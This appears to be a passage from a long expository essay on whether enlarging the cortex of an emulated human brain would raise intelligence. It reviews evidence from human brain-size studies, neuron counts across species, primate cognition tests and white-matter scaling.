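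Another of their results is a reason not to take these estimates too literally. Infant head circumference appeared to increase adult cortical area by 0.24 SD, but adult cortical area also appeared to increase infant head circumference, by 0.29 SD. The second effect is impossible, since infancy comes first. The genetic variants act from before birth, so adult area presumably stands in for cortical area earlier in life. Early cortical area and infant head circumference measure nearly the same thing, so each will seem to cause the other. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* (2021) links genes for a larger infant head to higher intelligence, but finds no such link for genes for a heavier or longer baby. General growth before birth therefore probably doesn't explain the link, and something about the growth of the head or brain probably does.

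Together, the genetic studies make it more likely than not that some of the correlation between brain size and intelligence is causal, though their estimates of how much differ. Like other evidence from people with large brains, they mainly help predict the effects of growing a larger brain from a simulated infancy.

### From volume to neurons

None of these researchers counted neurons, and brain volume also includes blood vessels, dendrites, insulated axons and supporting cells called glia. Researchers usually assume that volume closely tracks the number of neurons. In *Beyond a bigger brain* (2015), Ritchie and colleagues reason that larger brains tend to have more neurons overall and so could plausibly support more complex thinking. In *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021), Deary, Cox and Hill write of the field that "mechanistic accounts are lacking".

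Counts from dissected brains suggest that neuron number varies more than size does. The range of cortical neuron counts in the 94 brains that Pittella cites implies an SD of about 16%. The SD of cortical area is about 9% when men and women are also pooled. Unless counting error explains most of this difference, brain volume is a rather poor guide to neuron number, so the correlation between neuron number and IQ could be higher or lower than the 0.24 for brain volume.

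The correlation between neuron count and intelligence could be higher than the correlation between brain volume and intelligence. If neuron count is the true cause, volume is an imprecise measure of it, and measurement error weakens correlations. The correlation with neuron count could also be lower, because volume might matter for some other reason. For example, larger brains may have neurons with longer dendrites and more synapses. If that is why volume matters, an operator who added neurons with ordinary dendrites would not be adding what makes people with larger brains more intelligent.

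### The sex difference

Men have larger brains than women but about the same average intelligence. Cox and colleagues call this an apparent paradox and put the difference in brain volume at around 1.4 SD. If each SD of volume raised IQ by 0.24 SD, men would average about 5 points higher than women, but most studies find little or no difference.

Chou and colleagues report cortical area and reasoning scores for the same 11,289 people. Men had an average cortical area of 1,777 square centimetres and women 1,606, a gap of about 11%, or 1.27 SD. On the 13-question reasoning test, men averaged 6.94 correct answers and women 6.71, a gap of 0.12 SD, or about 2 IQ points. The difference in area predicts a gap of 4.6 points using the plain correlation of 0.24, and 2.5 points using the lower causal estimate of 0.13 per SD. The objection is fairly strong against the correlation but weak against the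 causal estimate. A single short test taken by volunteers can't settle the question, and on tests where men and women score equally, the absence of even a 2.5-point gap would be unexplained.

Women's brains may have some other advantage that makes up for their smaller size. Women in the sample had a thicker cortex, by 0.27 SD, but thickness is a poor candidate because Chou and colleagues found no sign that it affects intelligence. Alternatively, men's extra cortex may mostly go with a larger body and do little for thinking. The comparison of cows and mice suggests that this can happen on a much larger scale. Either way, two groups of people can differ by a tenth in cortical area with hardly any difference in average ability, so extra cortex does not reliably bring extra intelligence.

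Researchers disagree about whether brain size predicts intelligence equally well in women and men. Cox and colleagues found a correlation between brain size and g of 0.26 in women and 0.21 in men, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* (2022) reports a significant correlation for women in every group studied, but no significant correlation for men in two of them. If the second result is right, any single figure for the effect of brain size averages different effects in women and men.

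### What the numbers imply for a doubled cortex

In the sample that Chou and colleagues used, one SD of cortical area was about 8% of the average within each sex, so a cortex with twice the average area would be about 12.5 SD above average. Multiplying 12.5 by each coefficient, and then by 15 to convert to IQ points, gives a crude forecast.

The units are roughly comparable for the first three estimates. The population correlation of 0.24 is for whole-brain volume rather than cortical area, but volume varies by nearly the same percentage. Its SD in the UK Biobank sample was 9.5% with the sexes together, or about 8% after removing the sex difference. The sibling figure is also for volume, and siblings vary less than the population in both traits, so it is only approximately comparable. The estimate of 0.13 is for area, and researchers normally express such estimates in SDs of both traits.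 The estimate of 0.028 is less comparable. Feng and colleagues converted cortical area to SDs, but they measured executive function rather than IQ, using a composite score that may not have an SD of 1. The last row of the table is only an illustration.

| Estimate | IQ points per SD | 25% more cortex | Twice the cortex, straight line | Twice the cortex, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24, population correlation (Pietschnig and colleagues) | 3.6 | 11 | 45 | 32 |
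| 0.18, correlation between siblings (Lee and colleagues) | 2.7 | 8 | 34 | 24 |
| 0.13, Mendelian randomisation (Chou and colleagues) | 2.0 | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.028, executive function treated as IQ (Feng and colleagues) | 0.4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The forecasts for a doubling run from about 5 points to 45, depending on the study. The two right-hand columns differ because one assumes a straight line, which adds the same number of points for each extra square centimetre, and the other assumes a logarithmic curve, which adds the same number for each doubling, as the steady-gains prediction does. Over the small range of sizes in living people, the line and the curve are almost impossible to tell apart, but at twice the size they differ by 13 points in the top row. For a cortex ten times as large, the line gives a gain of about 400 points and the curve about 110, and an IQ score has no settled meaning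 at either level.

A curve that flattened completely at 30% above the average would also fit most of the data, because very few people have brains larger than that. Cox and colleagues excluded anyone more than 4 SD from the average, as researchers commonly do to remove errors. If brain volumes follow a normal curve, only about 25 of their 18,426 participants would have been more than 3 SD above the average. People with still larger heads often have a medical condition, which makes them hard to compare with everyone else. The human data can therefore reach only about as far as the 25% column, and there is little evidence even there.

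Any flattening within the normal range would be easy to miss. A correlation measures how closely the data follow a straight line, so it can be much the same whether or not the relationship bends at the top. Chou and colleagues also converted their measurements to ranks and fitted the ranks to a normal curve, which pulls in extreme values. A direct test would compare the slope among people with the largest brains to the slope among everyone else, but it would need a very large sample. Among 18,426 people, about 420 would be more than 2 SD above average. The slope within that group would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.27, which is larger than the slope of 0.24 to be detected. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take about 140,000 people with both a brain scan and a good intelligence test. A test that used everyone's data would be more sensitive, but most of its information would come from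 brains of ordinary size.

Even if intelligence rose linearly with brain size, that relationship would describe people whose whole brains are larger. Cox and colleagues found that thalamus volume correlated with g at about 0.25, more strongly than the volume of any single cortical region. White matter volume had a similar correlation. People with a large cortex also tend to have a larger thalamus and more white matter. An emulation with twice the cortex and its original thalamus would differ from them in its proportions as well as its size, and the coefficients in the table might not apply even if its cortex were enlarged by only 10%.

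## What neuron counts in other species predict

Human brains vary too little in size to show what doubling the cortex would do, but brain size varies far more between species. A smoky shrew has 9.8 million neurons in its cortex and a human about 16 billion, roughly 1,600 times as many. If animals with more cortical neurons consistently solve harder problems, the trend might extend to an emulated human brain with added neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued for years that the number of cortical neurons is the best guide to a species' mental abilities. To test this, researchers need reliable neuron counts and a fair way to compare the minds of species as different as macaques and crows, and they have had trouble getting either.

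### Two ways to count

Two of the human averages given earlier came from stereology. In this method, researchers count only the neurons inside small frames placed on a sample of slices, then scale up by volume. This works if enough frames contain enough cells, which is harder to achieve in a very large brain where neuron density varies between regions.

Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published an alternative in 2005, the isotropic fractionator, which removes the unevenness by turning the tissue into a soup. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Researchers weigh a block of tissue and grind it in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They add a fluorescent dye that marks DNA, stir the liquid until it is uniform and count the nuclei in four tiny samples. If the samples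 imply 2 million nuclei per millilitre and there are 100 millilitres, the block had 200 million cells. They then use an antibody to mark a protein in the nuclei of neurons. If it marks 50 of 500 nuclei, a tenth of the cells were neurons, or 20 million.

Grinding destroys all information about where the neurons were and what shape they had, and any neuron the antibody misses is counted as another kind of cell. Still, researchers who compared the methods, in one case on chimpanzee visual cortex, got similar numbers.

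### The primate rule and the rodent rule

*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 species whose neurons had been counted in this way. Among the non-primates, the mass of the cortex grows as the number of its neurons to the power of 1.69, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 49 times as heavy. Among primates the exponent is 1.09, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons is only about 12 times as heavy.

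The difference comes from the size of the neurons, including their dendrites and axons. The average cortical neuron is much bigger in larger rodents, so fewer fit into each gram, but only slightly bigger in larger primates. Other cells are about equally dense in every species. By a rough calculation, a cortex that followed the non-primate rule would need to weigh about 20 kilograms to hold as many neurons as ours.

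Humans loosely fit the primate rule. For a primate brain of human mass, the equation that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion that researchers counted. The human cortex therefore has more neurons than any other primate's because it is larger, not because it is unusually dense. Chimpanzees have 6 to 7 billion cortical neurons by actual count, and gorillas and orangutans have an estimated 8 to 9 billion, about half the human number.

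This mildly supports the steady-gains prediction. If primates got from a monkey's cortex to a human one largely by adding neurons of much the same size, an operator could perhaps keep adding them. Primate neurons could remain useful in a much larger cortex without growing as rodent neurons do, which matters in software even though the savings in mass don't. But the rule describes brains up to human size, and a doubled cortex would be larger than that.

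### Brain size and problem-solving in primates

*Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) draws on decades of laboratory studies to test whether some primates are better at solving problems in general. The data covered 24 genera and 30 test procedures, which the researchers grouped into nine kinds of problem. In one procedure, seven chimpanzees and 16 macaques had to work a piece of food along a bent wire, sometimes by first pushing it away from themselves. The chimpanzees did better overall across 40 different wires. The researchers ranked the genera within each procedure and found, using a statistical model, that the same ones kept coming out ahead. No genus excelled at one kind of problem in particular, and great apes outperformed the other groups.

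In 2007 Deaner, van Schaik and two other researchers compared these overall scores with eight measures of brain size. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, absolute brain size predicted the scores well, but measures that correct for body size did not. The usual correction is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) reports quotients of 2.4 to 4.8 for capuchin monkeys and 1.5 to 3 for gorillas and chimpanzees, although researchers usually consider the apes more capable. Deaner called complete correction for body size "almost certainly a mistake" but thought some correction was probably necessary, because otherwise elephants and whales should be cleverer than people.

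A newer test used much better data, from 421 primates of 41 species. An international group had hidden food under one of three cups and let each animal choose after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. In *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) found that species with larger brains chose correctly more often, while the encephalization quotient did not predict performance. The link with brain size was weak across all 41 species but strong in the 11 with at least ten animals tested. Among those 11, each doubling of brain mass went with about 8 percentage points more correct choices.

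An equal gain per doubling matches the steady-gains prediction, but the researchers fitted only that kind of curve and did not test it against one that flattens. The test also cannot show steady gains indefinitely, because scores cannot exceed 100%. Their fitted line, if extended, predicts 96% correct choices for a 1,400-gram brain and 104% for one twice as large. Larger-brained species also did better with no delay, when there was almost nothing to remember, so the scores partly reflect attention.

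In both the 2007 and 2024 studies, the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up nearly all of the human cortex, predicted performance no better than the whole brain did, which weakens the case for enlarging only the cortex. The cerebellum did about as well. These studies also don't show that neuron count matters more than size. In primates the two are so closely correlated (above 0.98) that van Schaik and colleagues did not try to separate them.

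### Self-control, and the trouble with birds

The best-known comparison beyond primates is a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues, who gave two tests to 567 animals of 36 species. In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always in one place, watches the experimenter move it, and fails if it searches the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to reach around the side of an opaque tube to get food, then has to do the same with a transparent tube instead of bumping into the wall. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

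That result may be less general than it seemed. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (2025) reports that brain size is linked to success on the A-not-B task only among monkeys and apes. The other groups did no better than chance, so the test can't rank their members. *The comparative science of "self-control"* objects that the study reveals nothing about how self-control evolved. Researchers usually reserve that term for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later, which is harder than stopping a movement.

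*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that the three species matched great apes at holding back a movement, though their brains are a small fraction of the size. Brain size did predict success among birds, as Chappell (2016) points out in *Bird brains*, but a crow scored as well as primates with far larger brains. Neuron counts explain only part of this mismatch. Crows and parrots pack their neurons even more densely than primates do, but a raven still has many fewer neurons in its equivalent of the cortex than a chimpanzee has. The cylinder task used to test the birds may also be a poor measure of self-regulation. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises this possibility, and parrots can wait a long time for a better reward.

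Almost all of this evidence concerns brain size, with neuron number inferred from it. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) know of only one study that compares cognition with actual neuron counts and controls for relatedness among species. It found that neuron number predicts how often wild birds invent new ways of feeding. Whether this holds for other animals or other abilities is unknown.

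### Whales and elephants

The most serious counterexample is the pilot whale, a large dolphin. Using stereology, researchers estimated that its cortex has more than 37 billion neurons, roughly twice the human number, yet few people think pilot whales are cleverer than we are. If the estimate is right, a cortex can have twice as many neurons as ours without producing superhuman intelligence, or at least any that we recognise.

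Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested these estimates on a minke whale, a species in which a 2007 stereological study had found 12.8 billion cortical neurons. They divided the cortex from the right half of one male's brain into 148 blocks, dissolved them all and doubled the neuron count. This gave 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion that the non-primate rule predicts for a cortex of that mass.

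| Species | Brain mass | Cortical neurons, dissolved tissue | Cortical neurons, stereology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | 16.5 billion in one study; 19 billion (women) and 23 billion (men) in another |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6 to 7 billion | – |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion | – |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
| Pilot whale | about 2,800 g | about 3 billion (predicted, not counted) | over 37 billion |

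Whether cortical neuron number is a good guide to intelligence therefore depends on the counting method. On the stereological figures, it is a very poor guide. On the other figures, whales and elephants have fewer cortical neurons than great apes, and humans have many more than any other animal in the table.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high figures on poor sampling. The 2007 study examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per counting frame. They also note that the two methods roughly agree on the minke whale's other cells, which are far more numerous and so harder to undersample.

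Neither argument is quite conclusive. In the dissolved brain, even the densest block of grey matter had less than twice the average density, so sampling only dense regions would not have produced a fourfold overestimate. Sparse sampling should also produce some estimates that are too low, yet the published ones for the minke whale, the pilot whale and the harbour porpoise are all far above the prediction. The agreement on other cells is a weak check, because if the antibody had missed 9.6 billion neurons, they would have added only about 7% to the count of other cells in the cortex. However, the antibody marked 54 billion neurons in the same animal's cerebellum, so it evidently works in whales.

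The lower count seems more likely to be right, because it covers a whole hemisphere and fits what the same method finds in the whale's hoofed relatives. But it comes from one animal, and from researchers who had predicted the result. Caspar and colleagues have withdrawn their earlier argument against neuron counts, which was based on whales. If they were right to withdraw it, supporters of steady gains no longer face that counterexample. They still gain no evidence about larger numbers, because large dolphins such as the pilot whale would no longer be the natural examples they had seemed to be of a cortex with about twice as many neurons as ours.

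### What the critics say

Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron number matters but consider it a noisy predictor and only one of many influences. They point out that it closely follows body mass, which accounts for about 80% of its variation among mammals and about 90% among primates. This suggests that many neurons are involved in running a bigger body. Tests within species, where bodies and brain plans are the same, are inconclusive. Guppies bred for larger brains performed better, but laboratory mice with more neurons did not.

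Body size is less of a problem for emulation than for zoology. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes the idea that a larger body uses more of a brain's processing capacity, so if two species have equal brains, the one with the smaller body should be cleverer. An enlarged emulation would keep the same simulated body, so none of its new neurons would have to manage extra muscle or skin. If the idea is right, comparisons between species underestimate how much each added neuron could contribute to thinking.

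Barton and Barrett (2025) go much further in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*. They doubt that there is any single quantity called intelligence that species have more or less of. In their view, an animal's thinking is inseparable from how it senses and moves, and ranking species by neuron number is like judging engines by the number of cylinders. That number may predict acceleration, but it explains little about how an engine works, and even less when car engines are compared with aircraft engines. They point out that human babies who fail the A-not-B task can pass it if an experimenter puts weights on their arms or stands them up. If posture can change the result, differences between a lemur's and a pigeon's performance may have little to do with their brains.

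This is a strong objection to comparing pigeons with lemurs, but a weaker one to comparing primates with each other, because most primates have good vision and capable hands. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson also averaged over many unrelated tasks so that a quirk of any one test would matter less. An emulation has the same body, language and habits before and after enlargement, so its operators could give it the same tests both times.

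In the whale study, Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors reply that the number of neurons in the cortex or its equivalent remains the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive ability across vertebrates, especially if one counts only the association areas. They concede that this assumes neurons are equally capable in every species, which may be false. The minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter dendrites and fewer connections than a giraffe's, and may use much of their energy to produce heat.

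An African elephant has around three times as many neurons in total as a human, with about 45 in its cerebellum for every one in its cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that the surplus serves movement and sensation, perhaps control of the trunk, rather than thought. This further assumption is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is true. Without it, one could suspect that researchers settled on counting cortical neurons because humans have the most of them.

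### From apes to an enlarged emulation

Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as the other great apes, and they have language, mathematics and space travel. The difference in neuron count does not explain the size of this leap very well, so another doubling would not necessarily bring a similar one. A chimpanzee has nearly two doublings more cortical neurons than a rhesus monkey, which has 1.7 billion. The increase from chimpanzee to human is smaller, at about one and a third doublings, yet most people would judge the gap in ability to be far wider.

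Many things besides neuron count changed as humans evolved from earlier apes. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reports that human cortical neurons have longer and more branched dendrites than a chimpanzee's, with four times as many spines, the small swellings where most synapses form. Twice the neurons with four times the spines would mean eight times as many of these connections, but an operator who doubled the neurons without changing them would only double the connections. The human cortex also has more areas than an ape's, so its extra neurons did not simply enlarge existing areas.

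Fossils are another reason to distinguish how a brain is organised from how many neurons it has. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall that lived in Indonesia until some 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, no larger than a chimpanzee's, but Mahon writes that it made sophisticated tools. By the primate rule it would have had roughly as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, so something other than neuron count probably explains the difference in toolmaking.

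Childhood changed as well. About 70% of a macaque's brain growth and 40% of a chimpanzee's takes place before birth, compared with 28% of a human's, so most human brain growth happens while the child is learning from other people. Much of what people can do also depends on knowledge that earlier generations worked out and passed on. An adult emulation already has language and this inherited knowledge, so doubling its cortex would not supply them again. The emulation might use the new neurons better than an ape could, because it has much more to apply them to, but comparisons between species cannot show whether it would.

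As the cortex grew in evolution, the rest of the brain grew too. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, and humans are close to that ratio. The known exceptions, the elephant, the brown bear and the minke whale, have many more. An emulation with twice as many cortical neurons and its original cerebellum would have about two, well below the usual mammalian ratio.

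Even for a larger brain grown from a simulated infancy, the comparison with other species therefore works best if operators enlarge the cerebellum and other structures along with the cortex. They would still be changing the number of neurons while keeping human wiring, childhood and culture, and no two species differ in that way. Differences between species offer no parallel for adding neurons to an adult brain.

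## The cost of wiring a larger cortex

Species with more cortical neurons also have more wiring connecting those neurons, and the wiring takes up a larger share of the space in larger brains. Hofman's argument for diminishing returns from larger brains depends on this. An emulation doesn't have to fit inside a skull, so part of his argument may not apply to it.

### How the number of links grows

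Suppose a cortex has U units and each sends a link to every other. Each unit then sends U − 1 links, so the total is U(U − 1). Doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of links. Ten units need 90 links, 20 need 380 and 40 need 1,560.

Connecting each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons to every other would take about 2.6 × 10²⁰ links. If a typical neuron has 5,000 synapses, the real cortex has about 80 trillion, so about one in three million of the possible links exists. An operator who doubles the number of neurons can keep that fraction the same, but then each neuron needs 10,000 synapses and the total quadruples. If each neuron keeps its 5,000 synapses, the total only doubles, but each neuron connects to half as large a share of the others.

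A compromise is to keep the number of steps a signal needs to cross the network the same. Hofman estimates that each cortical module, a cluster of neurons that works as a unit, connects to about a thousand others, and that a signal needs about two steps on average to get from one module to another. Two steps can reach at most 1,000 × 1,000 modules. If the number of modules doubles, each one needs about 41% more links to keep the rest within two steps, and the total number of links grows to about 2.8 times the original.

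Mammals seem to do something similar. In *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, Changizi (2001) examined how neurons' connections change with the volume of grey matter, which contains their cell bodies, dendrites and most of their synapses. He calculated that each time this volume doubles, the share of all neurons that one neuron contacts falls by about 21% (an exponent of −1/3), while the number of steps across the network stays at about two.

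In living tissue the links also get longer. If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, distances inside it grow by 26%, so linking the same fraction of neuron pairs would take about five times the total length of axon. In 1991 the neuroscientist James Ringo argued that brains have no room for this, so a larger brain must connect its neurons more sparsely or consist mostly of axons.

### How fast white matter grows

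In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski proposed a "universal" law that white matter volume in mammals grows as grey matter volume to the power of about 1.23. In *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (2003), Bush and Allman found an exponent of 1.28 for the neocortex but only 1.13 for the cerebellum, so enlarging the cerebellum takes proportionally less additional wiring than enlarging the neocortex does. In *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* (2010), Smaers, Schleicher and colleagues measured stained brain sections from monkeys and apes and found an exponent of 1.18.

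Two newer estimates come from MRI scans. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) covers primates, and *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) covers mammals from bats to antelopes. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) compares white matter with the number of cortical neurons, which is closer to what an operator would change.

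| Source | Animals | White matter volume compared with | Exponent | White matter after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sejnowski | mammals | grey matter volume | 1.23 | 2.3 times |
| Bush and Allman | 45 mammals | grey matter volume | 1.28 | 2.4 times |
| Puxeddu and colleagues | 103 mammals | grey matter volume | 1.16 | 2.2 times |
| Smaers and colleagues | 18 monkeys and apes | grey matter volume | 1.18 | 2.3 times |
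| Ardesch and colleagues | 14 primates | grey matter volume | 1.10 | 2.1 times |
| Hofman | monkeys, apes and humans | whole brain volume | 1.24 | 2.4 times |
| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues | 5 rodents | number of cortical neurons | 2.01 | 4.0 times |
| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues | 10 primates and a tree shrew | number of cortical neurons | 1.08 | 2.1 times |

White matter grows with grey matter volume in a similar way in rodents and primates, but when the number of cortical neurons doubles, rodents need four times as much white matter and primates only about twice as much. To find out why, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues counted the non-neuronal cells in the white matter. Many of these cells insulate axons, so their number should reflect the total length of axon. The researchers divided white matter volume by this number to estimate the average thickness of an axon. They then used that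 thickness and the area of the boundary between grey and white matter to estimate how many axons cross the boundary, and so what share of cortical neurons have axons that run through the white matter.

As the rodent cortex gains neurons, the share of them with long-range connections stays constant while the axons get thicker. In primates, the axons stay about equally thick, but the share falls by about 10% with each doubling of neurons (uncertainty range 2% to 19%). Primates therefore save space partly by leaving a larger share of their neurons with only local connections. The sample did not include humans.

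The researchers also estimated the computing capacity of the white matter, roughly the number of neurons with long-distance connections divided by the time their signals take. In primates, this capacity grows as the number of neurons to the power of 0.65, so doubling the neurons increases it by 57%. If signals took no longer in larger brains, the exponent would be 0.84 and the increase 79%. Every doubling brings the same percentage increase, which is compatible with steady gains. The measure is crude, though, because it leaves out what the brain does with the signals.

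Zhang and Sejnowski's law may not be universal. In *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019) found that the relation between white and grey matter differs between groups of mammals. They could predict this relation from the thickness and total volume of the cortex, regardless of how many neurons it has, using the same equation that predicts how much the cortex folds. They also concluded that white matter is not optimised to minimise wiring. The amount of white matter in a brain is therefore an unreliable guide to how connected its neurons need to be.

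### Sparser long-distance wiring

Ardesch and colleagues mapped which regions the axons connect, which can't be determined from volume alone. They used a type of MRI that measures the movement of water along bundles of axons. Their 14 species ranged from the Senegal galago, a small nocturnal primate, to humans, and varied 350-fold in size. They divided each hemisphere of the cortex into 50 regions and recorded which pairs of regions within the same hemisphere had a traceable connection.

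The share of region pairs that were connected fell from 52% in the galago to between 31% and 37% in the great apes, including humans. Long links also became scarcer. In chimpanzees, 59% of connections were longer than a fifth of the brain's front-to-back length, compared with 40% in humans. When the researchers gave every network the same number of links, paths between regions still took more steps in larger brains, and two regions linked to the same third region were more likely to be linked to each other (clustering).

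These percentages probably understate how sparse large brains are. Every species had the same number of regions, so a human region covers about 140 times as much cortex as a galago region. Yet one detectable bundle is enough to count two regions as connected. The method also misses some real connections and reports some that don't exist. Many species were represented by a single brain.

Puxeddu and colleagues looked for modules, or groups of regions with many links among themselves, in 201 brains. In larger brains the modules were denser and more compact, and the longest links were more likely to join different modules, though this second tendency was fairly weak (a correlation of 0.35). They also cite an earlier analysis of the same scans, which found that overall connectivity stays constant across mammals because species with fewer links between the hemispheres have more within them. This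 seems to contradict the falling percentages among primates, but the two studies used different species and measures. Both results are compatible with large brains having fewer links for their size, with those links well placed.

Similar differences appear among people. In *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014) scanned 138 adults and divided them into a small-brained and a large-brained half. The larger brains had 16% more volume, 20% more traced connections within the hemispheres and only 10% more between them. The software starts 20 traces from every small cube of tissue, so larger brains produce more traces, but this can't easily explain why one kind of connection increased more than the other. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared the volume of the corpus callosum, the main tract connecting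 the hemispheres, with that of the remaining white matter.

Among the 12 smallest and 18 largest brains, however, the ratio of connections between hemispheres to connections within them rose with size instead of falling. These groups are small, but the largest brains are the most relevant to enlargement.

### Hofman's limit, step by step

In monkeys, apes and humans, grey matter grows almost in proportion to the whole brain (an exponent of 0.985), while white matter grows faster (1.241). White matter takes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans, and it would take up about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain. Hofman uses growth rates like these to estimate the maximum size of a brain.

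The thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and other structures have to fit into the volume not taken up by the cortex's grey and white matter. On Hofman's curves, they grow until the brain reaches 3,575 cubic centimetres, when they occupy 366. At that size, the curves imply, each extra cubic centimetre of brain consists of about 0.63 of white matter and 0.37 of grey, which leaves nothing for the other structures. In larger brains these structures shrink, and they would disappear at about 8,750 cubic centimetres.

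A larger cortex is less interconnected. Hofman estimates that the human cortex has three times as many processing units as a rhesus monkey's and six times as many insulated axons. Tripling the units creates about nine times as many possible links, so the fraction that exists is about a third lower. Beyond his proposed maximum size, he expects the number of units to keep rising without a matching increase in axons. More of the wiring would then be local, and he bases the limit on this loss of integration.

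He reports two other calculations that give similar sizes. Axons enter and leave each fold of the cortex through its base, and in a 1984 model the total area of these openings peaks in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres. In 1995 Peter Cochrane and colleagues modelled processing capacity from interconnection and signal speed. They estimated that the best size is about twice the present volume and that the human brain performs 20 to 30% below the optimum. If they are right, enlarging the brain to that size would add only about 25 to 43% to its processing capacity.

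Most of the assumptions behind these figures are geometric:

- The cortex competes with the rest of the brain for one shared volume.
- Links have thickness and length.
- Axons must squeeze through the base of each fold.
- Signals take longer to cross a larger brain.

Hofman also assumes a "constant design", in which brains of any size keep the proportions seen in existing primates, and he treats the integration of information as the measure of intelligence. Neither assumption comes from geometry, and he has no observations of performance near the supposed maximum.

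Even for biological brains, the limit is very sensitive to the exponent for white matter. If we keep Hofman's values for a human-sized brain but let white matter grow at the rate Smaers and colleagues found, the other structures don't start to shrink until about 8,000 cubic centimetres. At the rate Ardesch and colleagues found, the shrinking starts only above 50,000. We should therefore have little confidence in the figure of 3,500 cubic centimetres, though the general tendency towards sparser connection is much better supported.

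An operator who enlarged only the cortex could unintentionally shrink the other structures' share of the brain. Doubling the cortex and its white matter while leaving everything else unchanged would reduce that share from about 20% to 11%, close to the 10% at Hofman's maximum. An emulation has no skull to force this reduction, so the operator could avoid it by enlarging the other structures too.

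### Which costs remain in an emulation

An emulation is not limited by axon volume, heat, blood supply or the crowding of folds, but every synapse still uses memory. At eight bytes per synapse, 80 trillion synapses need 640 terabytes. Doubling the neurons raises this to 1,280 terabytes if each neuron keeps the same number of synapses, and to 2,560 if the same fraction of possible connections exists. Connecting all 16 billion of the original neurons to one another would take about two billion terabytes, so an emulation has to be sparsely connected too. The computing load grows in much the same way, because each time a neuron fires, the program must deliver its signal to every synapse on its axon.

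Distance matters again once the emulation is spread over thousands of processors, because signals between neurons on different processors have to travel through a network. Schons expects the processors to spend most of their time moving data. Operators would save money by keeping densely connected neurons together, much as brains do, and each new long-range link would make that harder. But the program can wait for every message to arrive before simulating the next instant, so heavy traffic would make the emulation slower and more expensive without changing its thoughts. A living brain can't wait, so signal delays affect how it thinks.

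The hardest obstacle to remove is deciding which neurons should connect to which. Picking 5,000 targets for one neuron from 16 billion takes more than 100,000 bits of information. For 16 billion new neurons, that comes to over 200 terabytes, which the original scan can't supply. The human genome contains less than one gigabyte, so a growing brain can't follow a complete list of connections. It relies on general rules and learning, and the operators would have to do the same.

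Hofman describes one candidate rule, from Rodrigo Perin and colleagues, in which two neurons are more likely to connect if they already connect to many of the same neurons. Applied repeatedly, the rule sorts neurons into overlapping clusters. In the model, the reach of each neuron's branches limits the size and number of these clusters. An operator could extend that reach in software, but the rule would not specify which distant areas should communicate.

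### Whether more long-range links would help

If space is the only reason that large brains have few long-range connections, an emulation should benefit from having more, since its operators could add them without making anything else smaller. Ardesch and colleagues describe a bottleneck in these connections that may make it harder to integrate information across the brain. They also suggest that having fewer spare routes could leave the human brain more vulnerable to damage such as a stroke. Benson-Tilsen's proposals depend on much the same hope that more long-range connections would help.

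The frontal lobes provide some evidence that long links are worth the resources they use. Smaers and colleagues found that white matter scales with the size of the rest of the brain with an exponent of 1.33 in the frontal lobes but only 1.12 elsewhere. Frontal wiring kept expanding even as it required more resources, presumably because it was useful. Species with more frontal white matter than expected also tended to have larger basal ganglia, which would make sense if the two work together in choosing actions. However, this correlation comes from only ten species, and its margin of error just includes zero.

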